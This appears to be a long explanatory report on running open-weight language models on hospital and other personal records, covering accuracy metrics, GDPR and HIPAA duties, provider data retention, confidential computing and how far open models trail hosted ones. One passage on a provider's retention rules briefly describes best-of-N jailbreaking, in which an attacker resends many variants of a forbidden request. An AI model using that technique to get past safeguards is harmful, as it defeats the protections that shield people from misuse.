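# Self-Hosted Open-Weight Language Models for Sensitive Personal Data: Accuracy, Hardware, Cost and the Gap to Hosted Models

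## What self-hosting means, and the job to be done

Self-hosting a language model means running it on hardware that the organization controls, instead of sending text to a company that runs the model. Hospitals, insurers and public agencies consider it because much of their information about people is in free text, such as medical letters, case files and application forms, and the law or caution makes them reluctant to share it with outsiders. Self-hosting rules out the strongest models, which are not available for download, and someone has to buy, secure and maintain the machines.

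### What a language model does with a document

A language model is a program that continues text. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, 4,000 tokens is roughly 3,000 words. The model then calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one of the most likely tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it picks an end marker. To extract a diagnosis from a pathology report, a user supplies an instruction, the report and a list of fields, and the most probable continuation is usually the list with the fields filled in.

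A language model produces the statistically most likely result, which is usually right, but CNIL, the French data protection authority, warns that it can be plausible and wrong. When the report is part of the input, the right value tends to be the most likely one. The risk grows when the model has to answer from its training. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) gives the example of ICD-10, the international catalogue of diagnoses, which has more than 15,000 codes. A model that supplies these codes from training alone may mix editions of the catalogue or produce codes that do not exist.

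The constants in this calculation are the parameters, which the developer sets during training. Model names often include the parameter count, as in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 8 billion. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion. *Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care* ran Llama 3.1 8B locally to extract facts about mobility from German care notes. Models with more parameters generally do better but need more memory. Quantization reduces the memory needed by storing each parameter with fewer bits.

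Running a model on a record does not change the model's parameters, so the record does not become part of the model. Copies remain only where the surrounding software writes them, such as in logs, temporary files or backups. Who can see a record therefore depends mostly on who can access those copies, or the machine's memory while the model is running.

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, including both input and output. Most models supported up to about 128,000 tokens at the end of 2025, according to *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025). That would hold about thirty pathology reports of 4,000 tokens each, but a large collection of patient notes can run to several million tokens even after cleaning. Accuracy also often drops markedly well before the window is full. People who work with long records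 therefore filter or search them first and give the model only the relevant passages.

### Who can see the records

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it, subject to its license. Examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. An open-weight model is open source only if its license lets people use, study, modify and distribute it for any purpose. Providers of hosted models such as Claude or Gemini keep the parameters private, and customers send text to the provider's computers and get text back.

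*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025) is an expert report for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. It describes how a provider may log both the input and the answer to track down errors, and may later add both to training data. If the provider rents computers from a cloud company, that company could also expose the data.

Downloading the file makes it possible to avoid all this, but doesn't guarantee it. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for German companies, reserves the word "local" for models on an organization's own servers or devices. Everyday usage is looser and covers four quite different situations.

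The simplest self-hosted setup is a laptop or desktop computer, where only people who can log on to the machine, or who steal it, can see the records. In March 2025, *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data* judged the compressed models that fit on a consumer laptop not yet satisfactory for pathology reports. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) used gpt-oss 20B and two smaller models to extract data from endometriosis ultrasound reports entirely offline on commodity hardware. Desktop computers can now run much larger models, and *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) ran gpt-oss-120b on two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each.

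When an organization runs a model on its own server, its system administrators can also access the data, as can any intruder who obtains their rights. University Medicine Essen, a German hospital with records on 1.7 million people, extracts data with Qwen 3.6 35B on four NVIDIA H100 graphics processors (GPUs). Patient data never leave the hospital network, according to *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026). Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan runs the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 on one machine with eight GPUs inside a closed network, as described in *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026). An on-premises server can still open connections to the outside, so the platform in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* is designed to block unauthorized outgoing traffic.

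A rented machine in a data center feels much the same to use as one you own, but its operator runs the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer among several customers. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that prompts and answers sit in plain text in memory while the model runs. Whoever controls the hypervisor can read them, and so potentially can another customer or someone with physical access. Encrypting the disk and the network connection doesn't prevent this, because neither protects data while the processor is working on it. According to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* in Communications of the ACM, customers have to trust the operator not to look at their data, because typically nothing in the hardware stops it from looking. A software bug, a malicious insider or a stray crash dump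 could expose the data, often without a trace.

Newer processors from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA can close the gap through a feature called confidential computing. The hardware encrypts the customer's memory with keys that the operator never holds. Before sending any records, the customer gets a signed measurement of the loaded software from the hardware and checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same eight-GPU machine with the protection on and off. The protection reduced throughput by about 1–3% with well-configured software and by 30–40% with software as shipped. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection withstands an attacker.

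In the last arrangement, an outside company runs the open-weight model and sells access to it. For privacy purposes this is a hosted model, even though its weights are open. One such company, DeepInfra, generally does not log requests but reserves the right to view and log a small portion of them for debugging or security. Some customers reach outside providers through an intermediary such as Hugging Face, best known as a download site for open-weight models. Under its *Security & Compliance* terms, Hugging Face does not store the requests or responses it forwards, but each provider's own data policy applies to the text it receives, so the customer has at least two policies to check.

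CNIL generally favors on-premise deployment for personal data, but concedes that cost will push many organizations to rent infrastructure under a contract that specifies who may access what. It is warier of using a model through a provider's API, where the provider has almost all the control.

### Extraction and question answering

Organizations mostly want a model that processes personal records to do either extraction or question answering. Extraction turns free text or a form into named fields, such as a diagnosis, a date or an amount, typically using the same list of fields for thousands of documents. In question answering, a person asks about a record ("has this patient ever reacted to penicillin?") and the model writes a short answer.

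A wrong value in extracted data is easy to introduce and hard to find. If the model enters a tumor as stage T3 when the report has T2, the registry miscounts advanced cancers and a researcher may select the wrong patients for a study. Nobody is likely to notice, because the model was meant to save people from reading the reports. Some of these errors come from the documents themselves, since a report may list several diameters for one tumor, and the model and the human curator may pick different ones. A blank does less damage, because staff can see it and look the value up. Blanks still cause harm if they cluster in long or complicated reports, because those patients then drop out of the analysis. Registries that people fill in by hand also have many blanks. Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, used a reference registry in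 which the T stage was missing for 1,136 of 2,073 patients.

In question answering, by contrast, a missed fact is worse than a wrong answer. A wrong answer concerns one person and may lead straight to a bad decision, but the clinician or caseworker who asked can check it if the system shows the passage behind it. If the only mention of a patient's penicillin reaction is in a letter from eleven years ago and the search misses it, the system will answer that the record shows no reaction, just as it would correctly answer for a patient without the allergy.

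### Precision, recall and F1

Wrong and missing answers have different consequences, so researchers count them separately. Suppose a registry wants ten facts from a report, one per field, and the report contains all ten. Model A fills eight fields, gets seven right and leaves two blank. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 7/8, or 0.88. Its recall, the share of the ten facts that it extracted correctly, is 7/10, or 0.70. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.78. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so F1 is high only when both are high.

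| | Right | Wrong | Blank | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Model B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Model B has the best F1 but also the most wrong values. Over 100,000 such reports, it would put 200,000 errors into the database, compared with 100,000 for Model A and none for Model C. A hospital with staff to look up the missing values might reasonably choose Model C even though it has the lowest F1. If a report doesn't mention a field, the correct output is a blank, and any value the model supplies counts against its precision.

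### The registry example

The rest of the discussion uses one worked example. A hospital wants to build a cancer registry from 100,000 pathology reports by extracting a few fields from each, such as the organ and the tumor's type, stage and size. Each report takes about 4,000 input tokens and 60 output tokens, so the whole job takes about 400 million input tokens and 6 million output tokens.

The hospital and its registry are invented, but the token counts are realistic. Posta and colleagues measured a median of 3,926 input tokens and 63 output tokens per report when extracting seven fields from 2,073 Hungarian pathology reports. Reports in another language or from another hospital may well be shorter or longer. The output figure assumes the model answers directly. Many recent models can generate long intermediate reasoning first, which could easily push the 6 million output tokens much higher.

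The input is about 67 times as large as the output, whereas a chatbot may turn a one-line question into a page of text. The registry's total is large, but the two Mac Studios in *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* processed nearly three times as many tokens, 1,159 million, in the extraction stage alone.

### Why people run models themselves

The best evidence on why people self-host comes from enthusiasts. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running models on one's own hardware. They collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, sorted them by topic with software, and analyzed a sample of the most discussed threads by hand. The paper gives the sample size as 134 posts in one place and 124 in another.

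Members wanted control over the model as much as they wanted privacy. One complained that unannounced updates to a hosted model had broken their workflows. Such updates would also be a problem for a registry, because reports from before and after an update would no longer be comparable. Another member used models in therapy and needed patients' words to stay on the machine. Some wanted models without the providers' content filters. But members also complained that installation was fiddly and that open models lagged behind proprietary ones in general ability and in languages other than English. The posts predate every model now in use at Essen or Hokkaido, so the complaint about ability needs checking against newer evidence.

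Forum members reached different conclusions about whether self-hosting saves money. One put the cost of processing 8 billion tokens at $20 for electricity at home, against $400 through the cheapest hosted service. Another calculated that an Apple M4 computer would have to run at its limit for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices. At the first member's rates, the registry's 406 million tokens would cost about $1 in electricity or $20 through the hosted service. A bigger model would cost more either way, but a hospital that bought a server for this job alone would be very unlikely to save money.

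## Decide whether the records may leave the organization

Whether an organization may send records to a hosted model depends on what kind of data they contain, who would receive them, under what contract, in which country, and how long the recipient would keep them. It makes sense to check these in that order, because an early problem can rule out hosted models or shorten the list of providers. The most important rules here are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union and HIPAA, the health privacy law in the United States.

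### What kind of data it is

The GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable living person. Anyone who uses such information needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as consent, a legal obligation or a task in the public interest. Article 9 also prohibits processing special categories of data unless one of ten exceptions applies. These categories are health, genetic data, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life, sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Hospitals mostly rely on the exceptions for medical care, public health and research, and benefits offices on the one for social security law. Special-category data also appear outside hospitals, such as the health data in a housing application that mentions a wheelchair.

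The legal basis and the exception depend on the purpose, which in the registry example is recording cancers. A hospital that may lawfully build the registry by hand can generally rely on the same grounds when a model reads the reports. The model does change the risks, and Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Large-scale use of special-category data always counts as high risk, so the hospital must write an assessment for its 100,000 reports whether or not it self-hosts. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains after those measures, the hospital must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

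EU countries may add their own conditions for health data. In Germany, section 393 of the fifth Social Code lets health-care providers and insurers use cloud services for health data only if the service holds a security attestation called C5, and it restricts the countries where the processing may take place. In France, a company that hosts health records for a hospital needs HDS certification. Both rules limit the choice of providers but still allow hosted processing.

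Whether HIPAA covers a record depends largely on who holds it. The law applies to health-care providers that bill electronically, health insurers and the clearinghouses that pass claims between them. A diagnosis in a hospital's pathology report is protected health information, but the same diagnosis on a housing office's form usually falls outside HIPAA and under other federal or state law.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. One amendment would have let an organization treat data as non-personal if it could not identify the people in it, even if someone else could. A provider that received reports under code numbers might then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. The EU's privacy regulators objected. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) sets out the position that the member states' governments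 agreed on October 21, 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymization, the replacement of names with codes. They also proposed new safeguards for sensitive data in AI training, which do not concern a hospital that only runs a finished model.

The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position when White wrote, and once it does, the three institutions must negotiate a final text. Until they agree on one, the current rules stay fully in force, as the law firm NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* notes. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that, under those rules, coded data may already be non-personal for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. That seldom helps with free text, because someone must first find and remove the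 names and dates within sentences.

### Who receives it, and under what contract

Under the GDPR, the hospital is the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. A provider that only follows the hospital's instructions is a processor. Article 28 requires a contract between them that binds the provider to act only on documented instructions, hold its staff to confidentiality, secure the data, help the hospital answer patients' requests, submit to audits, and delete or return the data at the end. The provider also needs the hospital's authorization to use subcontractors, which for a model provider normally include at least one cloud company. Most large providers publish a standard version of this contract, so the hospital's main task is to read the list of subcontractors and the clauses on the provider's own use of the data.

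Those clauses matter because a processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. It then needs its own legal basis and its own Article 9 exception, which a software company would rarely have for a stranger's pathology report. Training on customers' inputs is the clearest case. Storing prompts to detect misuse is less clear, because the provider chooses that purpose but also has a duty to keep its service secure. A careful buyer asks whether the provider claims to store them as a processor or as a controller.

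The American counterpart is the business associate agreement. A hospital must sign one before it gives identifiable health information to a company that works on its behalf, and sending reports without one breaks the law even if nothing leaks. The agreement limits what the provider may do with the information. It also requires the provider to safeguard the information, report breaches, hold subcontractors to the same terms, and return or destroy the data at the end where feasible. The US health department can fine the provider directly, as well as the hospital. The agreement covers particular products, so it doesn't cover a report that a doctor pastes into a personal chatbot account.

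Data protection authorities have also issued guidance specific to language models. CNIL prefers on-premise deployment. In joint guidance from May 2024, Germany's federal and state authorities preferred closed systems to open ones, because inputs to a closed system stay within a limited group of users. Neither CNIL nor the German authorities ruled out hosted models.

Some of the guidance also applies to self-hosted models. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board advised organizations that deploy someone else's model to check, in proportion to the risk, whether the developer trained it on unlawfully processed personal data. The hospital can hardly audit the training data of Qwen or Kimi, but it can read the developer's documentation, look for regulators' rulings and record what it finds. The Board also declined to assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous,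 whereas Hamburg's authority had argued five months earlier that a model's parameters contain no personal data. If the Board is right, a downloaded model may itself be personal data, separate from any patient records the hospital enters.

### Which country

Sending records outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) is a transfer under Chapter V of the GDPR and needs a justification on top of the Article 28 contract. Remote access also counts as a transfer, for example when a provider's support engineer in California can open prompts on a server in Frankfurt.

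The simplest justification is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data essentially as well as the EU does. For the United States, the decision covers only companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework of 2023. The Court of Justice struck down both of the framework's predecessors, in 2015 and 2020. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the current framework in September 2025, but Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought it, appealed. A hospital that relies on the framework would be wise to have a fallback. The usual one is for both sides to sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses unaltered and to assess whether the destination country's law would prevent the recipient from complying with them.

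Article 49 lists exceptions for particular situations, such as explicit consent to a single transfer. According to NautaDutilh, regulators consistently hold that these exceptions cannot support systematic or repetitive transfers. Sending a stream of 100,000 reports is systematic, so the exceptions would not cover it.

Many providers will process and store European customers' data only in Europe, which avoids the routine transfer. If the provider is an American company, though, the CLOUD Act of 2018 still lets US authorities demand data it controls, wherever that data is stored. The chance that anyone would use this to obtain pathology reports seems small, but public bodies that worry about it tend to choose a European-owned provider or their own servers. HIPAA has no equivalent of Chapter V and does not forbid storage abroad, although a hospital has to consider the location in its risk analysis.

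### How long the provider keeps it

The big American model providers generally promise not to train on paying businesses' data by default, but free accounts often lack this promise. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API allowed it to use what people sent through the free tier to improve its products, and allowed human reviewers to read it.

A provider that doesn't train on prompts may still store them. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept API logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Under zero data retention, which customers usually have to apply for, the provider deletes inputs and outputs as soon as it has answered.

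The exceptions are in the product documentation and depend on which features the customer switches on. Under its zero-retention terms, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, still stores some metadata and a hash for a limited time when a customer uses prompt caching. Caching saves the provider from recomputing a passage that many requests share, such as the registry's instructions and field list. A hash is a kind of fingerprint from which nobody can simply read the text back. The terms also don't cover usage metrics that an administrator has enabled or anything that reaches outside websites during a web search. Anthropic warns that sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, aren't covered under a personal account.

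#### The newest models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention by default on its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs on every platform, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. The rule covered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model, and future models of similar ability. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and a filter that checks each request separately cannot detect the pattern.

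The company's employees could read a conversation in the copy only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. Approved reviewers could not copy or export anything, and a tamper-proof log recorded every access. The copy was deleted automatically after 30 days, except during a safety investigation or under a legal duty to keep the data. Customers who used Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud kept the copy in their own cloud environment, while Anthropic held it for those who used its API directly.

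Business customers disliked the rule, and Anthropic relaxed it in September with a scheme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the conversations in their own cloud account, under their own retention policies, while Anthropic's systems monitor them for misuse. The technology news site The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August. Anthropic's customers can also hold the encryption keys themselves and choose to have only automated review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic charges nothing for the scheme, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage. Eligible customers got true zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the rollout reached them, and a later version of Anthropic's retention page tells some organizations that they will be notified of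 this change. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the scheme entered public beta on November 24, 2026.

When the plan first leaked, the newsletter Popular AI (2026) objected in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that moving a mandatory copy is different from having none. That is correct, but how much it matters depends on the hospital's concern. If the hospital objected to an outsider holding patient text, the scheme largely meets that objection. If its policy forbids any stored copy of prompts, the scheme makes matters worse, because the hospital must secure another store of patient text and include it in its impact assessment.

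Anthropic left its terms for all other models unchanged, so a hospital with a zero-retention agreement could still run the registry job on a less capable Claude model with no copy retained. A buyer therefore has to check the retention terms for the specific model, and again before every upgrade.

#### When a court overrides the deletion promise

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The newspaper wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles and worried that users were deleting the relevant conversations. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts, the Team plan for small businesses, and ordinary API customers. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments,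 but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version or API customers with zero retention. OpenAI never stored the zero-retention customers' text, so it had nothing to preserve.

The parties agreed to end the arrangement, and Judge Wang approved the agreement on October 9, 2025. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs had ended on September 26. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order and continue preserving logs from accounts the news organizations had identified. The dispute over logs continued separately, and the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations.

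The episode gives a hospital good reason to prefer zero retention to a promise of deletion after 30 days. It is a weaker argument for self-hosting than it may seem, because a court can also order a hospital to preserve its own logs, although the hospital would then be a party to the case and could argue about its own patients' data.

### Hospital records on hosted models

Researchers run hosted models on hospital records under terms like these. *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and three other models could find the follow-up steps that patients need after leaving hospital, using 100 discharge summaries. The summaries came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records that researchers can get only by signing a data use agreement. The team used zero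 data retention to comply with the database's guidelines. MIMIC-III's curators had already removed names and other identifiers, so the study shows that custodians of sensitive text accept hosted processing on strict terms, but not whether they would accept it for identifiable records.

Stanford Health Care went further in the summer of 2023. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-week trial in which a language model drafted replies to real patient messages, and 162 clinicians could edit or discard the drafts. The model was connected to the hospital's electronic record system under HIPAA-compliant terms. The patients were identifiable and the drafts were used in routine care, so at least one large American hospital concluded that a contract was enough to let patient data leave the organization.

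### Confidential computing

Both a contract and a retention promise depend on the provider keeping its word. Confidential computing, the memory encryption that newer processors offer, puts a technical barrier in place of some of that trust. Besides protecting a rented server, it can protect a hosted service that a provider has built on it. The steps are roughly these:

1. The operator starts a virtual machine for the customer. The processor generates an encryption key that never leaves the chip and encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to memory.
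2. As the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software that it loads.
3. The customer sends a random number and asks for a report. The processor returns the fingerprint and the random number, signed with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report. The graphics processor supplies a signed report of its own.
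4. The customer checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects. If they differ, it sends nothing.
5. The customer sends the records through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected virtual machine. The model processes them there, and the answer comes back the same way.

The protection does not cover mistakes in the software inside the virtual machine. If that software writes prompts to an ordinary log file, anyone with access to the file can read them. The fingerprint is useful only if the customer knows which program it belongs to. That is easy if the customer built the software, but difficult if a provider built it and has not published it. The operator can still see when requests arrive and roughly how long they are, and can switch the machine off.

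Someone with physical access to the server can do more. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a homemade device, built for less than $1,000, between a server's memory module and its motherboard. The memory encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, and by watching for these repetitions they recovered the secret keys that sign the reports. With those keys, an attacker could make an unprotected machine pass the check in step 4. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products are meant to stop. The attack would be difficult in a large data center with guards and cameras, but the customer has to trust the operator to provide that security.

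The legal duties mostly stay in place as well. Under US health department guidance from 2016, a cloud company that stores encrypted health information is a business associate even if it has no key. In its recommendations on transfers, the European Data Protection Board found no effective technical safeguard for cases where a cloud provider needs the data in readable form and is in a country where the authorities' access to data goes too far. A lawyer could argue that confidential computing removes the provider's need for readable data, but a hospital would be taking a risk by relying on this argument alone.

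### What self-hosting removes and what it leaves

If the organization runs the model on its own server, no outside party receives the records, so there is no transfer abroad and no retention by a provider. Most of the organization's other duties still apply.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the organization's own server |
|---|---|---|
| Outside recipient | The provider and its subcontractors | None, unless an outside firm maintains the server |
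| Contract | Article 28 contract or business associate agreement | Only with such a maintenance firm |
| Transfer abroad | Possible, depending on the provider and region | None |
| Retained copies | The provider's logs, or none under zero retention, with exceptions | The organization's own logs and backups |
| Legal basis and Article 9 exception | Necessary | Necessary |
| Impact assessment | Necessary for large-scale health data | Necessary for large-scale health data |
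| Accuracy | The organization answers for errors | The organization answers for errors |
| Patients' rights to access and correction | The organization responds, with the provider's help | The organization responds alone |
| Security | Shared with the provider | The organization's job |

The GDPR still applies to personal data that never leave the organization. A wrong tumor stage in the registry breaches its accuracy principle whether a local or a hosted model produced the error. A patient who asks for a copy of their data is entitled to the registry entry and, if the hospital keeps prompt logs, probably to the relevant part of those too. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, so it would also apply to a benefits office that let a self-hosted model decide applications with no human involved.

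### Is a good contract enough?

Researchers at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland write in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) that regulatory restrictions prevented them from using external APIs or cloud services for patient data, so they tested only models they could run themselves. They argue that most health-care institutions cannot send patient data to the cloud because of ethical commitments, data protection rules and internal policies. It is worth finding out which of these applies before buying a server, because a hospital can change an internal policy and may be able to satisfy a data protection rule with a different provider.

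The better argument for local processing is that a contract gives the hospital a claim against the provider only after something has gone wrong, when a disclosed diagnosis can't be made secret again. Terms also change. OpenAI's customers learned in May 2025 that a court could suspend data deletion, and Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026 that they would have to accept data retention or do without the newest models. An organization that has built its work around a hosted model has little bargaining power when that happens, whereas it could keep using a downloaded model under the original terms.

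Both the GDPR and HIPAA provide for outside processors, and neither requires local processing. Hospitals already send identifiable records to laboratories, billing companies and the firms that host their record systems. If a hospital's records are already in Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, sending them to a model in the same cloud under the same contract adds little exposure. A hospital's own server can also be broken into, and a large provider may well have better security staff than a district hospital.

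Keeping everything local can also harm patients. The Lausanne team had three older graphics cards with 72 GB of memory in total and limited itself to models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, all released by early 2025. The best of these reached an F1 score of only 0.35 at finding the side effects of immune therapy in discharge letters. Newer models of that size are better and other hospitals have bigger machines, but if a rule forces an organization to use a model that misses most of what it is looking for, the rule protects confidentiality and makes care worse.

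The argument that a contract with the provider is enough seems legally stronger, except where a national rule, an ethics approval or a promise to patients specifically says otherwise. The hospital with the cancer registry could probably use a hosted model lawfully if it chose a European region, signed an Article 28 contract and got zero data retention for the specific model. It could also reasonably prefer to host a model itself to avoid rechecking a provider's terms every few months. The drawbacks of that choice depend on how much accuracy the hospital would lose and how much the machines cost.

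## Choose a model: how far open-weight models trail hosted ones

The strongest language models are hosted, so an organization that runs a model itself gets a weaker one. Researchers usually measure the gap by how many months ago the best hosted model scored as high as the best open-weight model does now. Estimates from 2026 range from two to ten months, depending on the tests, and a 2025 estimate for models that fit on one graphics card goes up to a year. Much extraction work is easy enough that a lag of this size hardly affects the results.

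### How to compute a lag

Researchers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, such as exam questions or programming problems. No single benchmark covers everything a model can do, so several organizations combine many of them into one number, called an index. An open-weight model's lag is the time from the date a hosted model first matched or exceeded its index score to the date the open-weight model came out.

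Raschka (2026) measured this lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Moonshot published the model's weights (its parameters) on November 4, 2026, and it scored 337 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since Kimi's release.

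Unlike the lag, which is a length of time, the score gap is the difference in points on a given day. On December 3 the best hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. When a better hosted model comes out, the score gap widens at once, but the lag barely changes. Kimi K2.6, the model that Hokkaido University Hospital runs, came out on April 20, 2026 with 151.6 points on the index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. The best hosted model was 6.1 points ahead of Kimi K2.6 on the day of its release and 7.8 points ahead three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

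Small errors in the scores can also change the estimated lag by months. Epoch AI's margin of error puts Kimi K2.6 between about 148 and 159 points. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, GPT-5 would have counted as its match and the estimated lag would have been more than eight months. A one-month difference between two estimates therefore means little.

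A lag measures the age of the hosted models that open-weight models have already matched, and doesn't predict when they will match the current ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 3.4 months behind in June 2026 because it matched GPT-5.4 from March. GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on the index used there, while Claude Fable 5, released a week earlier, scored 60. It was still unknown how long open-weight models would take to match Fable 5.

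For someone who self-hosts, the relevant date is when the weights are published, which can be weeks after the developer starts selling access. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers in October and published the weights in November.

### How the gap has moved

Epoch AI has published the longest series of estimates, listed by date in its *Open-weight models*. It has a general index that covers many subjects, and it also tests particular skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computer systems, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives figures from July 2026. Hugging Face, the download site, published a survey at the end of November, which is summarized in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

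| Date | Source | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | 3 months on average, or about 7 points |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | General index | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning from photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
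| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | 凤凰网 | General ranking | 2 to 5 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General index | 3 months |

Open-weight models have generally trailed hosted ones by around three or four months for more than a year, and by longer on specialized or long tasks. On a set of 70 short cyber tasks from AISI, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on few simulations, and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from either result. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held.

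Researchers disagree about the trend. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think it is a mistake to fit one trend line to several years of data, because benchmarks become less informative as developers learn to solve them. They divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open-weight models took to catch up with the hosted model that began each era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up in the era of models that reason at length before answering. In the era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, they took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and six to pass GPT-5.2. The researchers conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

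Three eras give little data for a trend, and choosing the first model in each takes judgment. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) probably gives a better description, that the gap "resets every release cycle". A hosted model jumps ahead, open-weight models catch up, and another hosted model jumps ahead. An organization choosing a model will therefore usually find a gap of a few months, although it could be unusually small or large on any particular day.

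The gap also grows for anyone who keeps running the same model. By October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon both had 166 points on Epoch AI's index, and two other models had more (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A hospital still running Kimi K2.6 would then have been about 14 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, nearly twice the average gap in May. The 14-point gap is a rough figure because Epoch AI sometimes re-estimates old scores.

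### Why private tests show a longer lag

In the spring of 2026, open-weight models trailed hosted ones by about four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones, whose makers keep the questions secret. These figures come from comparing when a hosted model and an open-weight model first passed each score level on a benchmark, with levels usually five percentage points apart. For example, DeepSeek's R1 passed several levels in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had passed 4.3 months earlier. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was smallest around that month and has grown since.

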